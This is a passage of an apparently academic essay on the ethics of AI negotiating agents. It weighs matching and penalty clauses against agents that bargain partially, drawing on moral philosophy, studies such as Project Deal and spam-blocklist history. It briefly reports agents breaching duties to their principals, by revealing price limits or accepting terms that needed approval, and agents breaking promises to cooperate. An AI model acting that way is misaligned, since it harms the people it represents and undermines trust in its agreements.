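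Smith argues in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules* that nobody can calculate what a code achieves at 90 percent acceptance without knowing what the other 10 percent would do instead, and people can reject a code in countless ways. Smith considers this problem fatal to rule utilitarianism. For the clause, the problem is at least partly empirical, because companies respond to profits and researchers could measure how they do so.

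Derek Parfit suggested writing such conditions into the rules themselves, for example "do A, unless too few other people do A, in which case do B". Ridge (2009), in *Climb every mountain?*, agrees that what is right depends on a code's effects at every level of acceptance, but thinks Parfit's formulation faces a fatal objection. Hooker and Fletcher object to conditional rules on more practical grounds, because people would have to learn and remember a long list of thresholds. This matters much less for software, though an agent would still need to know how many others had accepted the code.

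A conditional rule like Parfit's would rarely permit penalties. If fewer than 44 percent of restrained agents have a clause, penalties are too rare to make a strong partial code unprofitable. If more than 57 percent have one, matching alone makes it unprofitable. Penalties make the difference only between those two figures, so an agent would have to know that the market was in that range before it could justify imposing one.

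Smith raises another difficulty, which also applies to matching. Three factories share a river that stays healthy if no more than one of them dumps waste. Each factory follows the rule "dump if both others dump, burn your waste if exactly one does, and dump if neither does". All three could dump, or one could dump while two burn, and everyone would have followed the rule either way, so the rule has no definite consequences to evaluate. Similarly, if two agents each show restraint only when the other does, they comply with their clauses whether they split $100 or bargain each other down to $70. When Mirror met Mirror in Glass's tournament, the language model chose to share, but the text did not require it to. A developer can avoid the problem by making the clause depend on how the other agent would treat an agent that is always restrained, which is nearly the test Chivalry uses.

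### Using people as means

An effective deterrent may still be wrong because of how it deters. Many philosophers accept some form of the means principle, which holds that it is usually wrong to harm a person as a means to a goal. A penalty deters only because it hurts the person on the other side, so it uses that person as a means. Matching avoids this objection because it benefits Omar whatever companies do.

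Philosophers who defend punishment as a deterrent have tried to answer this objection by appealing to what the offender did. Warren Quinn's "The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish" (1985) begins with the right to protect oneself by making threats. Quinn imagines machines that detect an attack and punish the attacker automatically. He argues that if people may switch on such a machine to protect themselves, they may also punish. A reciprocity clause is similar, because a company sets it in advance and nobody decides again whether to carry it out. But Quinn's machine harms the attacker, who could have avoided the harm by not attacking, whereas the clause threatens a company and then harms Emma, who can't do what the threat demands.

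Daniel Farrell starts from self-defense. When either an aggressor or a victim has to suffer, the victim may make sure it is the aggressor. Tomlin (2017), in *Innocence lost*, notes that Farrell allows punishment only to avert threats that offenders themselves have created. This might allow Omar's agent to resist Lena's agent, but not to penalize Lena to protect next month's sellers from other people's agents.

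Victor Tadros goes further than Farrell, arguing that it is permissible to harm people as a means if they have an enforceable duty to accept that much harm for the same goal. An offender who has failed in his duty not to harm someone owes his victim the next best thing, protection from future harm. Punishment that deters others is one way to provide that protection, and Tadros extends the duty to cover other victims and eventually society as a whole. If squeezing sellers is wrong, Carla might have a small duty of this kind. Emma has no such duty because she has wronged nobody.

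Tomlin points out that this does not settle Emma's case, because people can have duties to help even if they have done nothing wrong. In his example, terrorists threaten an atrocity unless the government imprisons an innocent woman, Ruth, for a month. Tadros accepts that people must bear small burdens to save others from great harm, so Ruth probably has a duty to go to prison. Defenders of penalties could say that Emma has a similar but lighter duty, since $10 is a much smaller burden than a month in prison.

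The comparison helps defenders less than it seems to. Tomlin thinks that harming an innocent person is permissible only if the good vastly outweighs the harm. One penalty on one van has almost no effect on a company, and a penalty on Emma has even less effect than most. Defenders have a stronger argument if they count the effects of the whole scheme. If a million people each lost $10 and this ended a practice that cost sellers hundreds of millions of dollars a year, each of them might have a duty to contribute, much as they have a duty to pay tax. But that argument works only if clauses are common enough to change companies' behavior.

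Tomlin also explains what would still be wrong by comparing Ruth with Sarah, a murderer whose punishment deters others. Sarah should not receive compensation, because she has forfeited her right against punishment. Ruth has not forfeited hers, so she should be compensated afterwards even though the government infringes it for a good reason. By the same reasoning, somebody should give Emma her $10 back. The obvious candidate is the company that wrote the partial code, but Omar's agent has no way to collect from it.

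These arguments descend from an old objection to utilitarianism, that it would allow a sheriff to frame an innocent man if hanging him prevented a deadly riot. John Rawls replied in "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955) that utilitarians should evaluate the whole practice instead of the single act. He imagined "telishment", an institution whose officials may condemn innocent people whenever they think it would benefit society. The institution looks very hard to justify on utilitarian grounds once someone asks who would hold this power, what would limit it, and how people would feel if any conviction might be a sham.

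Some of Rawls's reply does not apply to reciprocity clauses. A clause can be public, and nobody has to pretend that Emma did anything wrong. Applying a clause to her is closer to what Tomlin, drawing on Saul Smilansky, calls indifference punishment, in which the authorities take too little care to find out whether someone is guilty. A clause that depends only on the agent's code does nothing to distinguish Emma from Carla.

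Rawls's question about who would hold the power does apply. Each company would decide for itself which competitors' codes count as partial, and every penalty would give a competitor's customers a reason to switch to the penalizing company's agent. A company would probably find partiality in other companies' codes more readily than in its own. Dillbary and Miceli find that enforcers who punish groups often ignore or discount the cost to innocent members, and those enforcers are mostly public officials, who don't gain customers by punishing people.

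## The case that matching is protection, not punishment

A developer whose clause only matches can say that Omar's agent is looking after Omar. It does not have to prove that the clause deters anyone or that Emma deserves to lose money. Similarly, someone who stops buying drinks for a colleague who never buys a round is not punishing him, and does not have to show that he deserves to pay for his own. On this view, restraint is a favor between agents, and matching means withholding that favor from an agent that would not return it.

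This argument works only if restraint is a favor. A borrower who stops repaying a loan also withholds money, but he owes it. If Omar's agent owes everyone restraint, withholding it from Emma wrongs her, whatever code her agent runs. Defenders therefore need a reason to think the duty holds only when the other side also shows restraint.

### Fair play

Hart gave one possible reason in "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, he argued that people who limit their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. Rawls developed the idea in 1964 and called the resulting duty "fair play". According to Simmons, in *The Principle of Fair Play*, Rawls had in mind a just and mutually beneficial scheme that requires some sacrifice from each person and produces its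 advantages only if nearly everyone cooperates.

Restrained bargaining mostly fits this description. Two restrained agents produce $100 from a van sale instead of $70, and each gives up the chance to take $70 for its own principal. But restraint can work without widespread cooperation, because two restrained agents can produce the full $100 even if all other agents bargain hard. An agent can also withhold restraint from one buyer at a time, which nobody can do with clean air.

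Philosophers usually appeal to fair play to show that people who benefit from a scheme owe something in return, such as obedience to the law. Matching requires only the weaker claim that fair play gives Omar's agent no reason to show restraint toward an agent that shows none. That claim holds because people owe fair play to others who cooperate.

That weaker claim avoids two well-known objections. Robert Nozick imagined neighbors who set up a public entertainment system and assign every resident a day to run it. He thought a resident who had enjoyed the broadcasts without agreeing to the scheme would not have to take a turn. Simmons objected that merely receiving a benefit, without accepting it, creates no obligation. Both objections would help Emma if anyone asked her to contribute, since she never accepted other agents' restraint, but matching does not require her to contribute. If the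 neighbors could stop broadcasting to a single house, a resident who refused to take a turn could hardly complain when they did.

George Klosko, the leading defender of fair play, requires such schemes to distribute benefits and burdens fairly, and this condition is more of a problem. If restrained agents came only with expensive phones, people with less money would miss out, and the scheme would be unfair to them.

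### Agents that cooperate with their own kind

In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) defends a similar policy on grounds of self-interest. He distinguishes straightforward maximizers, who always pursue their own advantage, from constrained maximizers, who hold back for the sake of a fair outcome that benefits everyone. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, summarizes Gauthier's main claim: it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally toward "those similarly disposed". Gauthier argues that constrained maximizers do better if they make up a large enough part of the population and can usually tell the two types apart.

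The van example shows how large that part would have to be. Suppose every agent is either partial or restrained with a matching clause. If agents never misread each other, a matching agent gets $35 against partial agents, the same as a partial agent would, and $50 instead of $35 against other matching agents, so even a few matching agents would be enough. If each agent misreads the other 12 percent of the time, as assumed earlier, a matching agent averages about $48.70 against its own kind and $33.20 against partial agents. A partial agent averages $39.20 against matching agents and $35 against its own kind. Matching then pays better once matching agents make up about 16 percent of the market.

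Peter Danielson turned such players into computer programs in *Artificial Morality* (1992). According to the publisher, his "moral robots" beat amoral competitors in a tournament of games. Each program can read the others, so two programs that wait for each other's decision may never reach one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes two of his programs that avoid this when they meet copies of themselves.

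A version of Gauthier's constrained maximizer cooperates if the other player would cooperate in return. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator also requires that the other player would defect if the reciprocal cooperator didn't cooperate. Both cooperate with each other and defect against players that always defect, but they treat players that always cooperate differently. If Omar's agent met such a player, it would settle for $50 if it were a constrained maximizer. If it were a reciprocal cooperator, it would take $70 and leave the other person with $20.

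The reciprocal cooperator scores higher, but it is not protecting anyone. Benefit to Omar cannot alone justify matching, because hard bargaining in a prisoner's dilemma would benefit him against any agent. Matching protects Omar only when he would otherwise get less than the $50 that two restrained agents would secure for him. Unlike the Cooperation coalition in Glass's tournament, a matching clause should therefore spare agents that are restrained with everyone.

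If Omar's agent mistakes a restrained agent for a partial one, it takes $70 and leaves someone else with $20, so the clause has made Omar the exploiter, just as the reciprocal cooperator's policy would. His agent therefore needs good evidence before it matches, especially because Omar profits from the mistake and has no reason to report it.

Gauthier's theory is also harsh toward people who have little to offer in return. A clause would share this fault if it treated everyone without an agent as partial. Someone who haggles by hand has no code to match, so restraint seems the right default. Gauthier's definition of constrained maximizers may not require exclusion, though. Sobel (1996) points out in *Must Constrained Maximizers Be Uncharitable?* that the definition still allows them to share the benefits of their cooperation with straightforward maximizers.

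### How people treat an AI that always cooperates

Omar needs protection only if others would take advantage of an agent that was restrained with everyone. The best-known evidence that they would predates the common use of AI agents built on language models. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) paid people to play economic games once with either another person or an AI. In the Trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chose between 70 points each and taking 100, which left the first player with nothing.

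Seventy-five percent of second players chose the even split when a human first player had trusted them, but only 34 percent did when the first player was an AI. Beforehand, 83 percent had expected the AI to cooperate and 79 percent had expected a human to, so pessimism about machines does not explain the gap. In a different game, where betraying a cooperative partner would have lost them points, people cooperated about as often with the AI as with a person. They apparently exploited the AI because they gained from it. In another of the games, people who exploited a cooperative AI also felt less guilty than those who exploited a cooperative person.

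The effect varies between countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues ran two of the same games with 600 people in Japan, also in 2021 (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 2025). In the Trust game, 56 percent of second players chose the even split with an AI and 66 percent chose it with a person, a difference that could be due to chance.

The original experiments also differ from a van sale in that no particular person lost money when a participant exploited the AI. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) tested whether this matters, using 1,198 people in the United States. About 30 percent of participants shared with another person. About 24 percent shared with a machine when another participant would receive its earnings, but only 9 to 14 percent did when nobody would or when participants weren't told whether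 anyone would.

Omar might therefore benefit a little if his agent made clear that it was acting for a person. But people may prefer not to know. Among those who played without any information about the machine's earnings, 42 percent said they thought nobody received the money, compared with 18 percent of people who read the same instructions but didn't play.

Making more recent agents kinder does not seem to have solved the problem. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), Wang, Song and colleagues recruited 1,152 students in China to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner and a short exchange of messages each round. The AI agents ran on GPT-4, and each had one of three personalities. When students knew they were playing a machine, they cooperated less with agents that always cooperated than students did with each other. They matched the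 human rate only with "fair" agents, which valued the joint result but gave slightly more weight to their own result. Wang and colleagues suggest that people respond well to a partner that is willing to cooperate but ready to stop if the other side doesn't.

In all these experiments, a person deals directly with a machine. In the van sale, Emma's agent does the bargaining, and its code determines whether it exploits Omar, however guilty she would feel. The experiments are better evidence about what customers will accept. If many people feel little guilt about exploiting a cooperative machine, a company that sells partial agents need not expect much resistance from its users.

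### Omar's complaint and Emma's

The objection from innocence starts from the fact that Emma did not choose her agent's code, but Omar didn't choose it either. He has no more control over her agent than she has, and he doesn't share in what it wins from other sellers. If it is unjust for people to lose money because of a code they did not choose, then unconditional restraint is unjust to Omar.

Scanlon's test, whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, suggests comparing the two people's complaints. Omar gets $20 under unconditional restraint, less than Emma, whereas nobody gets less than $35 under matching. So Omar has a stronger reason to reject unconditional restraint than Emma has to reject matching, at least if they are about equally well off. If Omar were a large dealership and Emma were struggling to pay rent, her $35 might matter more than his $15.

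Emma could reply that this comparison includes only final amounts and leaves out what each person loses. Matching takes $35 from her to give Omar $15. Whether that is the right way to count depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | No clause: Emma $70, Omar $20 | Matching: $35 each | Penalty: Emma $25, Omar $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her agent partial, his restrained: Emma $70, Omar $20 | No change | Emma −$35, Omar +$15 | Emma −$45, Omar +$10 |
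| Both agents restrained: $50 each | Emma +$20, Omar −$30 | Both −$15 | Emma −$25, Omar −$20 |
| Both agents partial: $35 each | Emma +$35, Omar −$15 | No change | Emma −$10, Omar −$5 |
| No sale: $0 each | Emma +$70, Omar +$20 | Both +$35 | Emma +$25, Omar +$30 |

Starting from $70 assumes that Emma may count on Omar's restraint whatever her own agent does, which is what the two sides disagree about. Saying that buyers like her normally get $70 doesn't settle this, because what they normally get depends on how common clauses are. They get $70 from restrained agents if none of those agents match and $35 if all of them do, so her complaint would disappear as clauses spread. But if matching wrongs her, it should still wrong her when more companies do it.

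Starting from $35 assumes instead that Omar is free to bargain hard with her. Defenders of matching like this baseline because it makes her loss zero, but they must first show that he has this freedom.

The no-sale baseline avoids both assumptions, since Omar has no duty to sell Emma his van. But it permits too much. Emma would still be ahead with $25, or with $1, so we can't use it to distinguish matching from a penalty or from almost any other treatment she would accept.

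The $50 baseline is the easiest to defend. It is Emma's share of the gain if both agents follow impartially justified rules, set before considering how to respond to an agent that doesn't. By this standard Emma does have a complaint, because she is $15 short, but it is mainly against her agent's developer. If her agent were restrained and Omar's agent kept its clause, she would get the full $50. If she kept her agent and Omar's agent dropped its clause, she would get $70, $20 more than her impartial share, and Omar would get $30 less than his.

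Someone who rejects the $50 baseline can still reach the same conclusion. In every row of the table where both people start at the same amount, Omar does worse with no clause than Emma does with matching. The result reverses only when Emma starts at $70 and Omar at $20. Choosing those amounts means treating her agent's partiality as fixed and his agent's response as an intrusion. I find this the most persuasive argument for matching because it doesn't depend on blaming Emma.

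It does not show that matching is always the best response. Matching wastes $20 more than having no clause, so it is hard to justify when a less harmful response would protect Omar equally well. His agent could first offer mutual restraint for this sale, or name a price that splits the gain evenly and refuse to haggle. Emma's agent might accept a fixed price it believes is final, even if her employer has locked its settings. She and Omar would then get about $50 each. Matching is best kept for when the other agent rejects such offers.

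A penalty cannot be defended this way, because it costs Omar $5 compared with matching. Both people do worse under it in every row of the table, so his agent cannot say that it took the extra $10 from Emma to look after him. Sellers who deal with the same buyer repeatedly may be an exception. If a dealer sold a van to Emma's employer every month, and one penalty persuaded the employer to switch to a restrained agent, the dealer would earn back the $5 on the next sale. But this is an argument from deterrence, and Emma would still be paying to change a decision that her employer made.

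### Duties that do not depend on the other side

Even a good defense of matching does not justify treatment below the minimum standard that every clause needs. International law has had to decide what such a standard should include in cases where far more is at stake.

Ordinary treaty law allows something like matching. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state may suspend a treaty with another state that has seriously breached it, except for rules that protect people under humanitarian treaties. Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention (1949) prohibits collective penalties and reprisals against civilians in enemy hands. A reprisal is a normally illegal act that one side commits to make the other return to the law. Its purpose is closer to that of a penalty than to that of matching, but the two treaties together rule out both penalties and matching against these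 civilians.

The innocence of the people affected does not fully explain this exception. If a state suspends a fishing agreement because its neighbor broke it, the neighbor's fishing crews may lose income even though they did nothing wrong. Civilians in enemy hands have stronger protection because armies owe them certain treatment as human beings, not as part of a bargain with their government. Philosophers call these natural duties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people have them simply because they are moral agents, and owe them to everyone of a certain kind, such as every rational being. Others still owe these duties to a government's citizens when the government commits misconduct, and to a developer's customers when the developer does.

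The legal scholar Mark Osiel examines the strongest challenge to this position in *The End of Reciprocity* (2009). He asks why the United States should restrain itself in detaining, interrogating and targeting terrorists who show no restraint in return. Osiel takes the complaint of unfairness seriously but defends restraint. He argues that the most important form of reciprocity is contributing to a wider legal order that can benefit all peoples, rather than tit-for-tat, and he also appeals to soldiers' sense of honor.

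Osiel's point about a wider order applies to agents on a much smaller scale. If agents lied whenever they judged that the other side's code allowed lying, everyone, including people who had nothing to do with the dispute, would have less reason to believe any agent.

The stakes of a van sale are far lower than those of war, so the comparison helps only to separate duties that depend on reciprocity from those that don't. One useful test is whether Omar's agent can fully perform a duty and still protect him. Restraint doesn't always pass, since showing it toward a partial agent leaves him with $20, but several other duties pass easily.

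The duty not to defraud is the clearest. Omar's agent can protect him from a dishonest buyer by checking that the payment has cleared before it hands over the van, or by calling off the sale. Lying about the brakes wouldn't protect him any further, and it could get Emma killed. The same applies to the duty to keep an agreement. The fair agents in the experiment by Wang and colleagues sometimes broke a promise to cooperate, mostly to avoid risk or an unequal result. An agent worried about either should ask for a deposit instead of making a promise it may break. The duties not to make threats and not to misuse private information also belong in this group, since an agent can drive a hard bargain without doing either.

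The duty not to exploit an emergency belongs there too, though it is easier to confuse with bargaining. Suppose Emma needs the van tonight to get her family away from a flood, and would pay up to $8,000 instead of $5,100. If her agent's code would let it exploit an emergency of Omar's, literal matching would let his agent demand thousands of dollars more, even though the flood has not made the van more costly for him to sell. At $5,050, he gets as much as he would have from a restrained sale on an ordinary day, so he doesn't need matching to protect him.

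Courts have long resisted bargains of this kind. In a 1903 English case, *The Port Caledonia and The Anna*, a tug's captain refused to throw a rope to a ship in danger unless he was promised £1,000. The ship's captain agreed, but the court set the bargain aside and awarded the tug £200. The rescuers' right to a reward for their work did not depend on whether the ship's owners would have been any kinder to them.

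## How much people know about and choose their agent's code

The defense of matching holds even if Emma has never heard of her agent's code. The case for penalties depends much more on how many people, like Carla, know how their agent bargains and could choose a different one. Most of the evidence on this is indirect.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) is the closest look at whether people notice how well their agent bargains. In December 2025, the company ran a week-long market for 69 of its San Francisco employees. Its model Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The researchers turned the answers into instructions, gave each agent $100 to spend, and let the agents haggle and make deals on Slack without anyone's prior approval.

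The researchers ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most capable models at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50 percent chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead of Opus. Participants did not know that the models differed. The real market turned out to be one of the all-Opus versions. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to exchange the goods.

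Opus did better on both sides of a sale. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Those are large differences in a market with a median price of $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. In one market, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while in another, Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

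People barely noticed a difference between having Opus and having Haiku as their agent. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Complaints in opposite directions could cancel out in these averages, but people were also about equally satisfied with their deals. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 preferred what they got with Haiku. With so few people, the true share preferring Opus could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent, so some of them may well have noticed a difference.

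Lena is in a worse position to notice than the participants, who could compare results from all four markets, because she sees only one price for one van. She would also have to notice a smaller difference. Being represented by Haiku cost a seller about 13 percent of the average price, while Lena's $15 shortfall under matching is 0.3 percent of the price of a $5,000 van.

Project Deal varied how capable the agents were but not how partial their codes were, and both models came from one company. It is therefore evidence about whether people notice that their agent is doing badly, but not about how codes differ. Partiality may be even harder to notice than weakness, because a partial agent does better in some deals and worse in others.

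If users notice very few bad deals, deterrence works only if almost every restrained agent takes part. By the earlier calculation, if users noticed one bad deal in twenty, 96 percent of restrained agents would have to match, or 94 percent would have to penalize.

People can't always tell from a deal that their agent failed them. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, negotiate refunds, bills and sales for a simulated principal. Of the agreements they reached, 48 percent breached at least one duty to her, for example by revealing her limit or accepting terms she should have approved first. Liu also added one sentence disclosing the limit to a simple scripted agent that otherwise bargained well. The other side then offered exactly that amount, which wiped out the principal's gain, but she would have seen only a deal within the limit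 she had set. Liu made the other side exploit such slips more aggressively than current models do, so real losses would probably be smaller.

### Who writes the instructions

In Project Deal, the instructions people gave their agents made little difference. One participant wanted to come across as nice to coworkers, and another told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining were not significantly more likely to sell. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less. If people's own instructions could change how an agent bargains, they might not need to know the developer's code.

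Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, found that instructions matter a great deal. They asked people to write a "strategic playbook" for AI agents buying and selling a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. Each person's bonus depended only on how much their agents won, and someone whose agents took half of the $4,000 in both roles earned $2.

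Although everyone had the same goal, the results depended heavily on who had written the instructions, and not only on the randomness in a language model's output. *Agentic Interactions*, Bronevetsky's (2026) summary of a talk by Imas, reports that differences between individual people accounted for 73 percent of the variation. The text of the instructions explained 63 percent, and measured characteristics such as demographics and negotiating experience explained about 17 percent. Changing the model made little difference.

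| | Project Deal | Agentic Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the instructions | Researchers, from a short interview | The participants |
| Chance to test them | None | Unlimited |
| Participants' goal | Whatever each person wanted | Winning as much as possible |
| What agents traded | Hundreds of belongings, with many possible partners | One car, with one partner at a time |
| Instructions compared | Aggressive or not | Full text |

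Anthropic acknowledges some tension between the two results, but the studies' designs explain much of it. Asking for toughness in an interview is a much weaker intervention than writing a playbook, testing it and revising it. Instructions also differ in more than toughness. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a competition in which people wrote the instructions for over 180,000 negotiations between agents. Warm agents did better on every main measure, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming value. In Project Deal, a seller's agent that pushed too hard could also lose the buyer to someone else, which couldn't happen when there was only one car and one buyer.

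For Lena, *Project Deal* implies that a remark like "be considerate" may do little and that she would need a different agent. *Agentic Interactions* implies that she could have real influence over her agent if she writes instructions well. Imas and colleagues call this ability "machine fluency" and find that it varies with people's characteristics. Holding Lena responsible for what her playbook produces would therefore partly mean holding her responsible for how well she writes instructions. Because the study paid everyone to win, it doesn't show how many people would tell an agent to go easy on the other side.

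Most people will not write a playbook anyway. The company that makes a shopping app writes most of the agent's instructions, so a finding that it matters who writes them is evidence of the company's influence more than Dev's. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts using nine models from three companies. By far the strongest influence on who got the gain was how patient the instructions told each agent to be, which accounted for 90 percent of the variation that the experiment's design could explain. A van buyer is unlikely to know that this setting exists.

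The buyer's share of the gain also depended on which company made the model. When both sides used the same model and the same style of instructions, buyers got an average of 40 percent with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen. A partial agent would favor its principal whether she was buying or selling, but Qwen's best model did poorly when it sold to other companies' models, so partiality does not explain these differences. Google's best model came closer to favoring its principal in both roles, taking 67 percent as a buyer and 48 percent as a seller against the other companies' best models, though skill could explain this just as well. A customer comparing the three companies could not have learned any of this from a test of general ability.

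Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up in which employees' agents traded books, again found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The researchers wrote the instructions they compared, so this is weaker evidence about what a determined user could achieve. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of books agreed with its principal's on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A setup conversation that short would probably convey even less about how someone wants strangers treated.

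### Defaults, switching and published rules

Few people change the model they are given. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, generally had to pick one from a menu. On a typical day, less than 1 percent of free users and 7 percent of Plus subscribers used one, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (quoted in Willison 2025). GPT-5 came with a router that chooses for the user, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* explains, and the shares soon rose to 7 percent of free users and 24 percent of Plus subscribers. Daily figures miss people who used a reasoning model once a week, and usage limits may have discouraged others. Even so, changing the default increased the use of reasoning models more than offering a menu had.

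The same launch showed that people can care about a model they never chose. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) reported that many users were angry that OpenAI had removed models they had grown attached to, and The Decoder reported that Plus subscribers could keep the older GPT-4o for the time being. But users rarely see how a model treats a seller, while its tone is visible in every reply.

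People do switch when they have a reason that is public and easy to understand. On February 28, 2026, after OpenAI made a deal with the US Department of War, the number of Americans uninstalling ChatGPT rose by 295 percent in a day, according to Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* (2026). Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that Claude, whose developer had refused to loosen its safeguards for military use, became the most downloaded app in the country. Anthropic also made switching easier by offering a prompt, reproduced by Willison (2026), that people could paste into their old assistant to list everything it had stored about them.

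This is somewhat encouraging for deterrence, but a jump of 295 percent doesn't show what share of users left, and Axios called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear. Users were also reacting to a company's choice of customer, which made national news, and a code that costs them $15 on a van would not get that attention.

Companies have little reason to publicize such a code. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy points out that people can't see how an agent was designed or whether it favors sponsored products, and that companies have no incentive to show them. Many users may not want to read the code, either. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) describe the demand for agents as a trade-off between making good decisions and saving effort, and someone who delegates a purchase to save time won't want to spend that time reading a company's rules.

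Probably only a tiny share of users have read OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, since few would even open a menu to get a better model. Those who read either document still get only a rough guide to how their agent bargains.

### Agents that employers choose

Many of the agents that already negotiate for money work for businesses. Liang and Xu report that Walmart uses Pactum's agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that Boeing and BP use similar services. The principal in these deals is a business that chose its agent. It has a purchasing department and can switch agents, so it is a much better target for a penalty than Emma.

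A salesperson on commission or a contractor with a fixed budget might be in Emma's position, but most employees whose company gives them an agent do not personally pay for its bad deals.

People would find it hard to supervise their agents. By August 2026, agents working interactively with staff at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees did (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produced. Few employers use AI as heavily as Anthropic, though Wilmers and colleagues think the company could be an early indicator of what happens elsewhere.

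Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that companies often rely on users to catch an agent's mistakes without giving them the authority or resources to do it, so users risk becoming "liability sponges". It says that to oversee a system effectively, people need to know what it can do, see what it is doing, control it, and be able to step in quickly. Emma can't control her agent if her employer has locked the settings, and she may not be able to do the rest if she has forty other agents' work to check.

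Online marketplaces could put more people in her position. Liang and Xu mention that individual sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace, can have an agent called FishBargain haggle for them. A seller who can turn such an agent off is in Dev's position. If a marketplace hid the listings of sellers who turned the agent off, its sellers would be in a position closer to Emma's.

### How common Carla, Dev and Emma are

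Dev is probably a typical consumer, since few people seem to change what they are given, and few can tell from their results that another agent would have done better.

Consumers like Carla, who know that agents' codes differ and choose an agent on that basis, seem rare. The people who left ChatGPT in February 2026, by contrast, were responding to a headline. Businesses like her may be common, since a purchasing department that compares agents by how much they save does roughly what she did. But the department might know only that an agent gets low prices, not whether it does so through skill or by squeezing suppliers.

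People in Emma's position are probably less common than people in Dev's for now, because few workers have their own money at stake in an employer's agent. That could change quickly if employers start paying people according to what their agents achieve.

If this is roughly right, a penalty on consumers would usually fall on someone like Dev. The fair-opportunity test calls for warning and easy switching, and at present he seems to get little of either.

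### An experiment on who switches

To find out what people like Dev would do with a real choice, researchers could run a market like Project Deal's, with real goods and money, but use one model throughout and vary the code, so that half the participants start with a restrained agent and half with a partial one. Some participants, chosen at random, would get a plain description of their agent's code before the first deal and, after each deal, an estimate of what the other code would have earned them. A second random split would let some participants change codes with one tap and require others to set up a new agent from scratch. The researchers would mainly measure who switches codes and in which direction.

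This experiment would need many more people than Project Deal had. To reliably detect a rise in switching from 10 to 20 percent, the researchers would need about 200 people in each group, or 800 for the four combinations of disclosure and switching cost. They could add a fifth group with locked settings and ask its members which code they would choose, to estimate how many people in Emma's position would switch if they could.

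If people with a partial agent left it only when they had both the information and the easy switch, then Dev is staying out of ignorance and inconvenience, and it would be unfair to penalize him before he has the information and an easy way to switch. If most of them kept it even then, they would look more like Carla. The complaint about fair opportunity would then be much weaker, but so would the hope that customers will push companies to change.

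People might also switch to the partial agent once they learn that it wins $70 from sellers without a clause. The researchers should therefore run some markets in which fewer than 57 percent of restrained sellers match and others in which more do. If well-informed buyers care mainly about money, they should switch to the partial agent in the first kind of market and away from it in the second.

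## What happened when customers and litigants paid for others' rules

Nobody has run that experiment, but people were losing out because of rules somebody else wrote long before AI agents existed. In the 1990s and 2000s, volunteers fighting spam cut off innocent customers of internet providers that tolerated it. In 2025, a web security company took action against an AI search engine, which affected its users. In 1895, the US Supreme Court refused to give a French judgment full effect because French courts did not give full effect to American ones. In each case, someone hoped or claimed that the pressure would make a provider, company or country change its rules. Most reports that the pressure worked come from the people who applied it.

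### Blocking a spammer's neighbors

Whoever runs a mail server decides which other servers it accepts mail from. From the late 1990s, many administrators relied on blocklists, published lists of internet addresses that had sent spam or helped spammers. One of the first came from the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS), which grew out of a list kept by the engineers Paul Vixie and Dave Rand. Each internet provider set its own rules about which customers to tolerate, and some kept spammers who paid their bills.

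Blocking a spammer's own address is self-protection, but some blocklists also blocked other customers of the spammer's provider. The Spam Prevention Early Warning System (SPEWS), run by anonymous volunteers, did this openly. *Spam. Again* (Silzer, 2002) quotes an observer, Hansel Lee, on how it worked.

1. SPEWS listed the spammer's addresses.
2. If the provider did nothing, SPEWS added neighboring addresses, which gave those customers a reason to complain or leave.
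3. If the provider still did nothing, SPEWS widened the block further.
4. In the end, it listed the provider's whole network.

Only the first step reliably keeps spam out of inboxes. The later steps block people whom nobody suspects of spamming, and administrators who use the list lose legitimate mail that their users wanted. Those steps are therefore penalties aimed at the provider.

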